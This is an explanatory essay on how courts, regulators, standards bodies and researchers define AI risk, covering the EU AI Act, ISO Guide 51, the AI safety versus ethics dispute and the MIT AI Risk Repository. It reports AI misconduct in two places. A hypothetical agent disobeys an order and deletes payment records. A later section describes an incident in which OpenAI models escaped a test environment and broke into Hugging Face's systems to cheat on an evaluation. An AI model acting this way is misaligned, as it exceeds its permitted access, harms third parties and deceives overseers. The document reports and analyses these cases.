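# How Courts, Regulators, Standards Bodies and Researchers Define AI Risk

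## What "AI risk" means and which harms are in dispute

"AI risk" usually means harm that artificial intelligence may cause, together with some judgment of how likely and how severe that harm would be. Legislators, standards committees, scientists and companies reporting to investors all use the term, but they do not all mean the same harms by it. Most of them count a criminal turning a chatbot against its users, but they disagree about whether to count the electricity AI consumes and the jobs it takes over.

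Suppose a company builds an AI model in a data center that uses as much power as a small city. It lays off most of its customer service staff because a chatbot based on the model now answers customers. A thief gets past the chatbot's safeguards and uses it to empty customers' accounts. The company also runs an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and the agent ignores an instruction to leave the payment system alone and deletes some of its records.

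The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has a category of "serious incident". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's list of terms, defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The theft and the agent's damage would both qualify if they were bad enough. On the most natural reading, the data center would not qualify even if it harmed the environment, because a data center that runs as planned is neither an incident nor a malfunction. The layoffs would qualify only in an unusual case, for instance if an AI system had picked the people to dismiss in an unlawfully discriminatory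 way.

*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assessing AI in India, draws the line slightly differently. It counts something as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably fix it. Better safeguards might have stopped the thief and better training might have restrained the agent, so both cases count. Layoffs do not, because *ASTRA* puts labor market disruption in a separate category that technical changes alone cannot solve. The data center is harder to classify. A more efficient model would use less power, so the rule taken literally includes electricity use, but the definition behind the rule (a design flaw that makes a system deviate from its intended function) seems to exclude it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, explicitly lists the energy consumption of data centers as a risk.

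### Harm and risk

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a guide for people who write safety standards for all kinds of products. *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The 1999 edition said "physical injury", as does *harm* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary. Dropping "physical" leaves more room for harms such as a chatbot deepening someone's depression, but the definition still excludes lost wages. Unless unemployment makes them ill, workers who are laid off have suffered no harm under Guide 51, so their layoffs do not count as a risk, however likely they were.

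Other definitions are wider. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) also includes psychological, reputational and economic harm, as well as harm to human rights or to public interests such as democratic institutions. The EU's legislators defined risk in terms of harm but did not define harm. The nearest substitute is in Article 1 of the Act, where the EU undertakes to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. Employment is not listed separately. Defining harm as damage to people, property, rights, institutions or the environment would cover all four of the company's harms.

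Harm, hazard and risk are also easy to confuse. In Guide 51, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the gap in the chatbot's safeguards, and the harm is what the customers suffer. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in the opinion piece *Risks vs. Harms*, complain that companies and academics regularly confuse the terms, and cite a Microsoft classification that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. They describe risks as negative impacts that will occur, which leaves out the uncertainty. Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu, in *The terminology of AI regulation*, are closer to ordinary usage. They describe a risk as something that has not yet occurred but might, and count widespread job displacement as one. Pownall and Kanayama also suspect that companies like the word "risk" because it shifts attention from present damage to what might happen in the future. They may be right, but they give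 no evidence of that motive.

The definition of risk that most safety law relies on comes from Guide 51, where risk is a "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Article 3(2) of the AI Act follows that wording almost exactly. A small calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how it works. Guide 51 splits the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Say that 20,000 of the chatbot's conversations each year involve a customer's account. A thief takes over 1 in 1,000 of them, which makes 20 takeovers. The company's fraud team blocks the payment in three cases out of four, so five customers lose money, at $8,000 each:

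20,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/4 × $8,000 = $40,000 a year

Suppose the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of destroying records worth $400 million. The expected loss is also $40,000 a year. Few people would treat the two risks as equal, since the company can absorb the first loss every year and the second would probably ruin it. Aggarwal and colleagues define risk as the product of likelihood and severity. Guide 51 calls it only a "combination" of the two, and advises standards writers to decide what is acceptable for both components.

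The calculation also applies to a harm that is certain. If exhaust from the data center's generators does $40,000 of damage to the neighbors' health every year, the probability is 1 and the result is again $40,000. This definition does not exclude known harms, so anyone who wants to leave electricity out needs another reason.

The probability of harm from AI is hard to estimate. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from long records, as Aggarwal and colleagues point out, but AI failures have no comparable history, and often only their severity can be assessed. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, add that most published measurements are of what a model can do. Capability is a source of risk, but estimating the risk requires working out the steps from the capability to the damage and how likely they are. Many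 organizations use broad categories when they can't get precise figures. The British government's National Risk Register, for example, plots categories of likelihood against categories of impact.

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, which ISO now lists as due for revision, instead defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". According to the notes reproduced in ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, an effect is any deviation from what one expected, and it can be positive, negative or both. Under this definition, the company's layoffs could be a positive risk if the chatbot saved more money than planned. The workers' lost income would count only if their welfare was one of the company's objectives. Touzet and colleagues prefer Guide 51 because ISO 31000 is mainly a tool for an organization managing its own affairs, while advanced AI puts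 people outside the organization at risk. The two definitions conflict when a standard based on one has to support a law based on the other.

Aggarwal and colleagues argue that in India, where the state sees AI as a means of development, risk should include the failure to reach a public goal. Their example is a farming tool that helps large landholders but not smallholders with poor internet connections. Economists and investors use "risk" to mean variability or to mean uncertainty about returns.

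### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

The thief and the agent are examples of two kinds of harm that most lists separate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally. "Misuse" on its own usually has this meaning. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse", a term in both Guide 51 and the AI Act, is use, with or without ill will, that the supplier did not intend but that follows from predictable human behavior, as when a teenager treats a homework chatbot as a therapist.

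Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The disobedient agent is a malfunction but not yet a loss of control in this sense, because the company's staff can still switch it off. In a looser sense, people have lost control once they can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a system. For the severe scenario to happen, Bengio and colleagues say, systems must be able to undermine control and tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the access to do damage. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction.

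Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for too many important decisions without any system resisting them.

### Five tests for drawing the line

Those who decide whether a harm is an AI risk mostly rely on one or more of five considerations, often without naming them.

One distinction is whether the harm is uncertain. Electricity use is a known effect that a regulator can treat like any other industrial input. Bengio and colleagues concentrated on issues that "remain particularly uncertain" because they thought policymakers most need help where the science is least developed. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) make a similar division in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the German Informatics Society. They treat energy and water use as AI's direct footprint and reserve "systemic environmental risks"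 for less predictable effects of AI's spread through the economy, such as rebound effects, where efficiency gains lead to more consumption. The division is not clean, because the size of a known effect can still be uncertain. Schön and colleagues cite a McKinsey forecast of 171 to 219 gigawatts of worldwide data center demand in 2030, against about 60 in 2023.

Definitions of AI risk also differ on whether intended outcomes count. Software that replaces workers does what its makers built it to do, so people who think of risk as things going wrong will not count it. But the answer depends on whose intention one considers, since a thief who uses AI to steal intends the harm and the developer does not. Aggarwal and colleagues count malicious deepfakes as a safety risk, because missing safeguards are a design flaw, but exclude autonomous weapons in war, because the weapon performs as designed.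 An employer who automates a call center intends to save on wages and may regret the hardship to workers.

Some people ask whether the harm is specific to advanced AI. Criminals emptied bank accounts before chatbots existed, data centers are also used for streaming video, and earlier machines put people out of work. The usual measure is marginal risk, the increase over what existing technology already makes possible. If three of the five robbed customers would have fallen for an ordinary telephone scam anyway, the chatbot's marginal risk is $16,000 a year, not $40,000. The EU's legal term "systemic risk" uses a version of this test, since it covers only risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The result can change as the technology does. Some economists whom Bengio and colleagues cite expect much lower wages and employment if AI comes to outperform people at nearly all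 tasks, which no earlier machine has done.

Rules built around incidents are a poor fit for trends such as a slow decline in hiring, which, unlike a theft, does not happen on a particular day. This is true even when the definition is generous. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* allows an incident to be an event, a circumstance or a series of events, but someone still has to decide where the series starts. Lists of risks can include trends more easily. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a category for long-term, cumulative effects on employment, education and social cognition alongside its category for catastrophes, and describes the current harm as limited and the effects as building up over time.

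Harms also differ in whether they can be traced to one developer or to many actors. Scholars writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a center at Columbia University, argue that most harm from AI comes from the interaction of models, organizations and social conditions, so testing models one by one misses much of it. They draw a comparison with Hurricane Katrina, after which the authorities responded to the broken levees with a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. They propose involving more parties in reducing harm, and having organizations that use AI assess their own uses of it and leave systemic risks to others. A rule that holds one company responsible is easier to apply to a disobedient AI agent than to a weak job market.

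That agent passes all or nearly all of the five tests. The layoffs fail most of them, but because their wider effect on employment is uncertain, they fit the scope Bengio and colleagues set, which includes labor market impacts.

### Who draws the line

Research funders help define AI risk by choosing which projects to finance. Germany's research ministry, for example, financed a project on the "systemic and existential risks" of AI, for which Schön and colleagues studied rebound effects and electronic waste. Scientists influence such choices by agreeing on priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published by Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, gives loss-of-control risk assessment its own heading, though nobody is obliged to follow such a list.

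Standards bodies adopt a document such as Guide 51 only if at least 75 percent of the national members that vote approve it, and the standards written under it are generally voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. Legislators can impose duties directly, and those in the AI Act increase with the level of risk. According to *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the vast majority of applications, including spam filters and customer service chatbots, carry few or no obligations.

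Courts decide which damage a company must pay for and what evidence a jury may hear. Securities regulators require companies to disclose whatever a reasonable investor would consider important, a test known as materiality. Under that test, a harm can be material whether it is certain or uncertain, intended or accidental, so the electricity bill and the severance payments can be as material as the theft or the agent.

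## AI safety and AI ethics as separate research fields

Most academic research on harm from AI belongs to one of two fields. AI ethics researchers mainly study how automated systems harm people now, for example when a bank's software treats some loan applicants unfairly. AI safety researchers mainly study how to stop AI systems from behaving in ways nobody wants, and many worry most about systems more capable than today's. Legislators and funders have to choose whom to ask for advice on AI risk, so it matters where researchers draw the boundaries of each field.

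In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, a Semafor article, Albergotti (2024) writes that for most of the previous decade "AI safety" was an informal name among a small group who worried about largely theoretical catastrophes, and that people who studied algorithmic bias or surveillance thought they worked in a different field. The name did not always imply catastrophe, though. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that set much of the early technical agenda and dealt with unintended and harmful behavior caused by poor design.

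AI safety and AI ethics researchers clashed publicly in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long focused on extinction risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 2,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed within days. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four objected, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered people toward the risks of imaginary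 digital minds.

DAIR, Gebru's research institute, published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which attributes the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the priorities in the Future of Life Institute's letter benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

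Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Leading AI scientists and company heads signed it, asking the world to take the danger of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement mentioned none of the harms the four critics had listed. In June *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 response, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

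### How much the term should cover

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a broad definition of "AI safety", which they call the Safety Conception. A research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They explicitly include harm from the energy used to train models and the economic effects of automation, as well as from terrorism and autonomous agents. The definition excludes questions that aren't about harm, such as whether a company has any right to the power its AI gives it, or how to build AI that improves political representation. It also largely excludes work on holding people accountable after the damage is done, because that mainly serves justice.

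Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare this definition with two narrower ones they find in practice. Some researchers and organizations define the field by catastrophic harm from future systems. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which looks for hazards in engineered systems such as aircraft and power plants. This second definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition best explains why existing safety research belongs together, and which would lead to the least harm.

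On explanation, they point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, and someone who studies only the bomb instructions misses this shared cause. Some catastrophes, such as the permanent loss of political power through the erosion of democracy, are larger versions of harms that ethics researchers already study.

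To compare the harm done by narrow definitions of AI safety, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent. The second ranks them by how much catastrophic harm from future systems they are expected to prevent, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The second and third communities reject some useful projects and ignore some useful experts without considering their merits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broad field need not neglect catastrophe, because work on it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect that it would not prevent the most harm.

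The argument is strong against arbitrary exclusions, but it assumes that people can estimate how much harm each project will prevent. That is hard to do for a kind of failure with no track record. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that research on current systems is easier to assess, so a community that ranks everything on one scale may come to favor work whose benefits it can measure. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility could reasonably prefer a separate field that protects research on it. Their practical proposals are more modest than the argument. They call for shared conferences, funders who do not insist on a link to catastrophe, and no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams inside AI companies.

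Albergotti's article argues for a narrow term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for more than a decade, told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted people to name their specific concern, such as deepfakes. Albergotti compares a broad term to requiring the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm, to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who have lost their jobs and reduce carbon emissions. Albergotti argues that no agency or profession has the capacity for all of that, so one term should not cover it either.

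Limited capacity is a good reason to divide the work among several agencies, but those agencies can still use the same word, as they do with road safety and food safety. Yudkowsky's point is better, because using one word for different problems does encourage people to treat them alike.

A person who attended a panel of the committee that advised the White House on AI feared that combining bioweapons with content moderation would make conservatives hear "AI safety" as "woke AI". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that this has happened and that "safety" has become anathema to the administration and many in Congress. The essay blames the ethics side, but that is one observer's account, and officials who dislike regulation may have come to dislike the word on their own. Yudkowsky also suspected that people working on AI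 bias were broadening the term to end work on extinction risk, but he offered no evidence of such a plan.

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputes the history of this split. She says that academics and technology companies' trust and safety teams defined safe algorithmic systems broadly from the start, and that the British government narrowed the definition in 2023 when it set up an institute for advanced AI. That same weekend, the US vice president gave a speech on AI safety that covered teenagers' mental health, fraud against the elderly and algorithmic surveillance of workers.

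### Concept creep

A third account treats both fields as newcomers. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, borrow the term "concept creep", which the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual broadening of words about harm. One of his examples is bullying, which researchers in the 1970s defined as deliberate, repeated aggression by a child toward a weaker one. Haslam calls the later expansion to milder behavior, such as single or unintended acts, vertical creep. He calls the expansion to new kinds of behavior, such as shunning a colleague or harassing someone online, horizontal creep.

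Fearnley and Habli compare AI safety with the meaning of safety in safety science, the study of accidents in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, the same three things that Guide 51 covers. The definition allows acceptable risks because hardly any system is free of risk. Fearnley and Habli find that AI safety has spread to new kinds of harm (horizontal creep) in two directions. One is toward systemic injustice, as in the discussion paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, which listed bias and disruption of labor markets among the harms to assess. The other is toward extinction and the loss of human control. AI safety has also spread to less severe harms (vertical creep), including damage to mental wellbeing that falls short of trauma, such as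 anxiety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. By the safety-science definition, pollution from a data center's generators is closer to a safety problem than layoffs or the loss of human control.

Safety science was a long-established discipline, but not everyone who popularized the phrase "AI safety" worked in it. Fearnley and Habli concede in a footnote that they compare safety in general with AI safety as well as tracing change over time. They support their claim with examples from reports and papers, but do not count how often researchers used the word "safety" in each sense. Their evidence shows clearly that the meanings of "safety" differ, but less clearly that one grew out of the other.

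They take no position on whether broadening the meaning of "safety" is good or bad overall. One benefit is that people who manage risk have to look beyond data quality and model design to how a system affects its users and institutions, and can see how different harms interact. Another is that a developer writing a safety case has to specify which harms it covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular purpose. The British nuclear industry developed safety cases more than sixty years ago, and most still deal with physical harm.

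The drawbacks of a broad concept of AI safety include factions and overload. John Tasioulas, then director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli also fear "safetywashing", meaning the presentation of a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety, and they think a vague concept makes this easier. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the same word for a danger of the narrow concept, which is that a company can warn of future catastrophe while resisting rules on the products it sells today. Companies could exploit either definition, so safetywashing is a weak reason to prefer one. Fearnley and Habli ask researchers, practitioners and policymakers to state which concept they are using.

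### What the two fields study

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety up to July 9, 2025. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, both dating from 2018: 833 from the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society and 942 from the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they assembled its 1,780 papers by adding work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, to an earlier collection. What counts as safety research in this study therefore depends partly on whose work they chose to include.

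The researchers drew up categories of risk for each field over three rounds. One of them then assigned up to three categories to each paper based on its title and abstract, with the papers and categories in random order. The ethics list has six broad categories and 60 narrow ones, including biased automated decisions, political polarization, emotional reliance on AI and the abuse of crowdworkers. The safety list has seven broad categories and 56 narrow ones, including jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), sycophancy and weaknesses of models whose parameters anyone can download.

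Studies of AI's effects on working conditions and the environment are much more prominent in AI ethics than in AI safety, while catastrophic risk and self-improving agents are almost exclusively safety topics. Both fields study misuse, and ethics papers now also cover jailbreaking and the poisoning of training data. A government that consulted only safety researchers would probably hear a good deal about misuse and disobedient agents, but little about electricity use or layoffs.

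The fields share concerns, including systems nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, and models that fail when conditions change. But they approach these concerns differently. On governance, for instance, ethics researchers ask who is liable, while safety researchers ask how to keep a system reliable throughout its life. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also annotated every paper using the two fields' combined lists of categories. Among papers that pay the other field little attention, 17 percent of the categories assigned to ethics papers and 28 percent of those assigned to safety papers came from the other field's list.

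Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read the 3,536 papers with an available full text and give each two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engages with the other field and one for how far it combines AI safety and AI ethics. Classing each score as high or low gives four types of paper.

| Type of paper | Engages with the other field | Combines the two | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
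|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright. But only 32 papers in the collection did so, far fewer than one might expect from the public quarrel of 2023.

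Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves to check the model. Agreement was at first only moderate for engagement and lower for combination (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.48 and 0.38). Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if convinced. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but it also meant the check was not independent of the model. The term "disengagement" also sounds more hostile than it is, because they describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions but apply the same label to a paper about image recognition that never mentions ethics. They did not score other neighboring fields in the same way, so it is unclear whether 95 percent is unusual.

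They propose building on shared problems and leave the reconciliation of communities and worldviews to others. Their five "bridging problems" are:

- what tests of AI systems can actually establish, which people in both fields doubt
- conflicts between safeguards, since some methods that reduce toxic output have made models more biased against marginalized groups
- open models, where safety researchers fear misuse and ethics researchers fear concentrated power
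- the behavior of many AI systems together, a subject of only six papers that reach across the fields
- public oversight of the race between developers: 13 of 38 bridging papers in safety discuss oversight, such as audits and incident reports, but only 1 of 21 in ethics does, and about one in seven papers in each of the three rarer types discusses the race

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose problems on which the two fields already overlap, so their list omits electricity and job loss, where there is little overlap. They also left out funding, lobbying and the safety field's online forums, and say that money and politics may be the main causes of the fiercest disputes.

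### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The *Nature* editorial and the "Stochastic Parrots" reply both assume that attention to extinction comes at the expense of other concerns. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) trace this worry to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, and test it experimentally in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

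Three online experiments in 2024 involved 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms such as bias, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

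Headlines about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose. In the first experiment, people who read the extinction headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

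In the second experiment, however, readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and after a correction for testing so many, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment did not reproduce the drop. Ratings there were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. That experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one. The article's title is still firmer than its results, which show no consistent distraction but cannot exclude a small effect or one that builds up over months of coverage.

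An experiment of this kind also provides little evidence about legislators and funders. A survey respondent can rate extinction and bias at eight out of ten each, but a parliamentary committee has only a few days for hearings and a foundation has a limited budget, so giving more to one subject leaves less for others. Testing for distraction in these institutions would require comparing agendas, laws and grants from before and after the warnings of 2023. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the question of institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

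The evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract legislators from nearer dangers is anecdotal and mixed. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. In September 2026, while warnings from the heads of AI companies dominated the news, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) asked the British government for a single AI regulator and for ways to obtain redress. But the committee's job is human rights, so one would not expect it to be distracted.

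The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument but now says it was wrong at both levels. In his informed opinion, the safety and ethics coalitions have repeatedly benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they are unwilling to work together.

Campaigners may have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

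In *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026), Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia, argue from human rights that people describe risk as though it were a property of the model, and that this determines who has to deal with it. If the danger is in the model, the experts are the company that built it and the specialists who test it, and questions about who was hurt, what rights they had and who must compensate them get pushed aside. Domino and Weedon think risk taxonomies contribute to this, both those written by companies and academic ones such as the MIT AI Risk Repository.

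Their main example is an incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to collect data for cheating on an evaluation. Reporters wrote of a "rogue" agent. The independent investigation excluded governance from its scope, but it described several human decisions about the test's design and setup that had contributed to the incident. Domino and Weedon argue that stories about a runaway machine hide such decisions. The incident could also count against their argument, because a technical investigation of the kind they criticize revealed those decisions. Others support their general point. Within ten days, 80 organizations and individuals had endorsed an open letter from MAP-AI, a project run from Delhi and by the Global Network Initiative, that called for human rights to be at the center of AI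 governance.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* makes the safety side's usual argument that different worries about AI seldom compete. It argues that learning one more reason to fear AI seldom makes people less afraid of the others, and that most measures against present harm either reduce extinction risk or don't affect it. The essay concedes that a fixed budget forces a choice, and that some remedies that work today would fail with more powerful systems. These points concern attention and resources, and they don't settle whether people who lost data in a break-in like the one at Hugging Face should have a claim against anyone.

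## Two lists of AI risks compiled by experts

The MIT AI Risk Repository, one of the taxonomies that Domino and Weedon criticize, is a free online database of risks drawn from other lists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) instead choose a limited number of risks and assess the evidence for each on behalf of governments. Both lists include misuse, loss of control and the effects of AI on jobs. The repository also includes environmental harm. Bengio's group gave it a section in 2025 but dropped that section in 2026.

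### Building the MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, compiled *The AI Risk Repository* because existing lists of AI risks used the same words for different things. Some lists use "privacy" for the danger that a model will leak personal data from its training, and others use it for freedom from government surveillance. The team collected the existing lists and sorted their contents into common categories. They included only English-language documents that proposed their own classification of AI risks and covered more than one kind of risk, industry and place.

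Their searches produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers read titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and put the most promising records first. They stopped after 7,945, when relevant records were no longer turning up, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Since May 2024, experts and members of the public have suggested another 122 documents, and the team has accepted 31.

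Team members copied each risk word for word from its source. The first version of the repository, in August 2024, covered 43 documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the fourth version added nine documents in December 2025, including the British government's discussion paper for its 2023 summit. The repository now lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

The team sorted the risks twice, once by cause and once by kind of harm. Each time they tried an existing scheme on a sample, changed it where risks did not fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. For causes, they began with a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The final version records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. For kinds of harm, they began with six areas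 from a 2022 taxonomy by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Many risks from systems that fail or pursue goals of their own fit none of the six, so the team added a seventh.

The result is 7 domains and 24 subdomains. Each percentage below is the share of documents that mention at least one risk of that kind.

| Domain | Documents | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | Unfair discrimination 63%; toxic content 33%; unequal performance across groups 16% |
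| Privacy and security | 67% | Loss of privacy 56%; security weaknesses in AI systems 34% |
| Misinformation | 47% | False or misleading information 37%; loss of a shared reality 16% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | Disinformation, surveillance and influence 51%; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm 60%; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation 37% |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | Overreliance and unsafe use 33%; loss of human agency 34% |
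| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | Concentration of power 41%; inequality and worse employment 44%; devaluation of human effort 32%; competitive dynamics 21%; governance failure 27%; environmental harm 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | AI pursuing its own goals 49%; dangerous capabilities 26%; lack of capability or robustness 56%; lack of transparency 30%; AI welfare and rights 3%; multi-agent risks 7% |

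Sorting the risks by cause gives Domino and Weedon some support. The original sources attribute 42 percent of the risks to a decision or action of an AI system and 38 percent to humans. Even for environmental harm, they attribute 46 percent of cases to the AI system and 29 percent to humans, although people decide to build data centers. The sources disagree about whether inequality and worse employment are intentional. They present the harm as an expected result of someone's goal in 35 percent of cases and as an unexpected one in 22 percent, and leave the question open in the rest.

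### What a count of mentions can show

By this count, 73 percent of the documents name misuse, 49 percent name AI that pursues its own goals, 44 percent name inequality and worse employment, and 38 percent name environmental harm. The ranking depends partly on how Slattery and colleagues drew the categories, because misuse is a whole domain and the other three are subdomains. The most common kind of misuse appears in 60 percent of documents. Among whole domains, socioeconomic and environmental harm is named slightly more often than misuse.

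The categories do not quite match the harms either. The employment category also covers inequality and bad working conditions, so fewer than 44 percent of documents may mention job loss itself. None of the 24 subdomains is called "loss of control". The closest is AI pursuing its own goals, but the gradual handover of decisions to machines falls under loss of human agency.

The documents are not independent of one another. Three are papers by the same DeepMind group, and all three name both worse employment and environmental harm. The team developed its domains from a scheme in one of these papers. The 38 percent also includes the 2024 and 2025 editions of the report by Bengio's group, which both name environmental harm, though the report has since dropped the subject.

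The rules for inclusion have the opposite effect, because they exclude a paper that is only about the power consumption of data centers. One person coded each risk, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* provides the closest thing to an outside check. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to assign the repository's risks to the seven domains, and the model agreed with the human coders 83 percent of the time.

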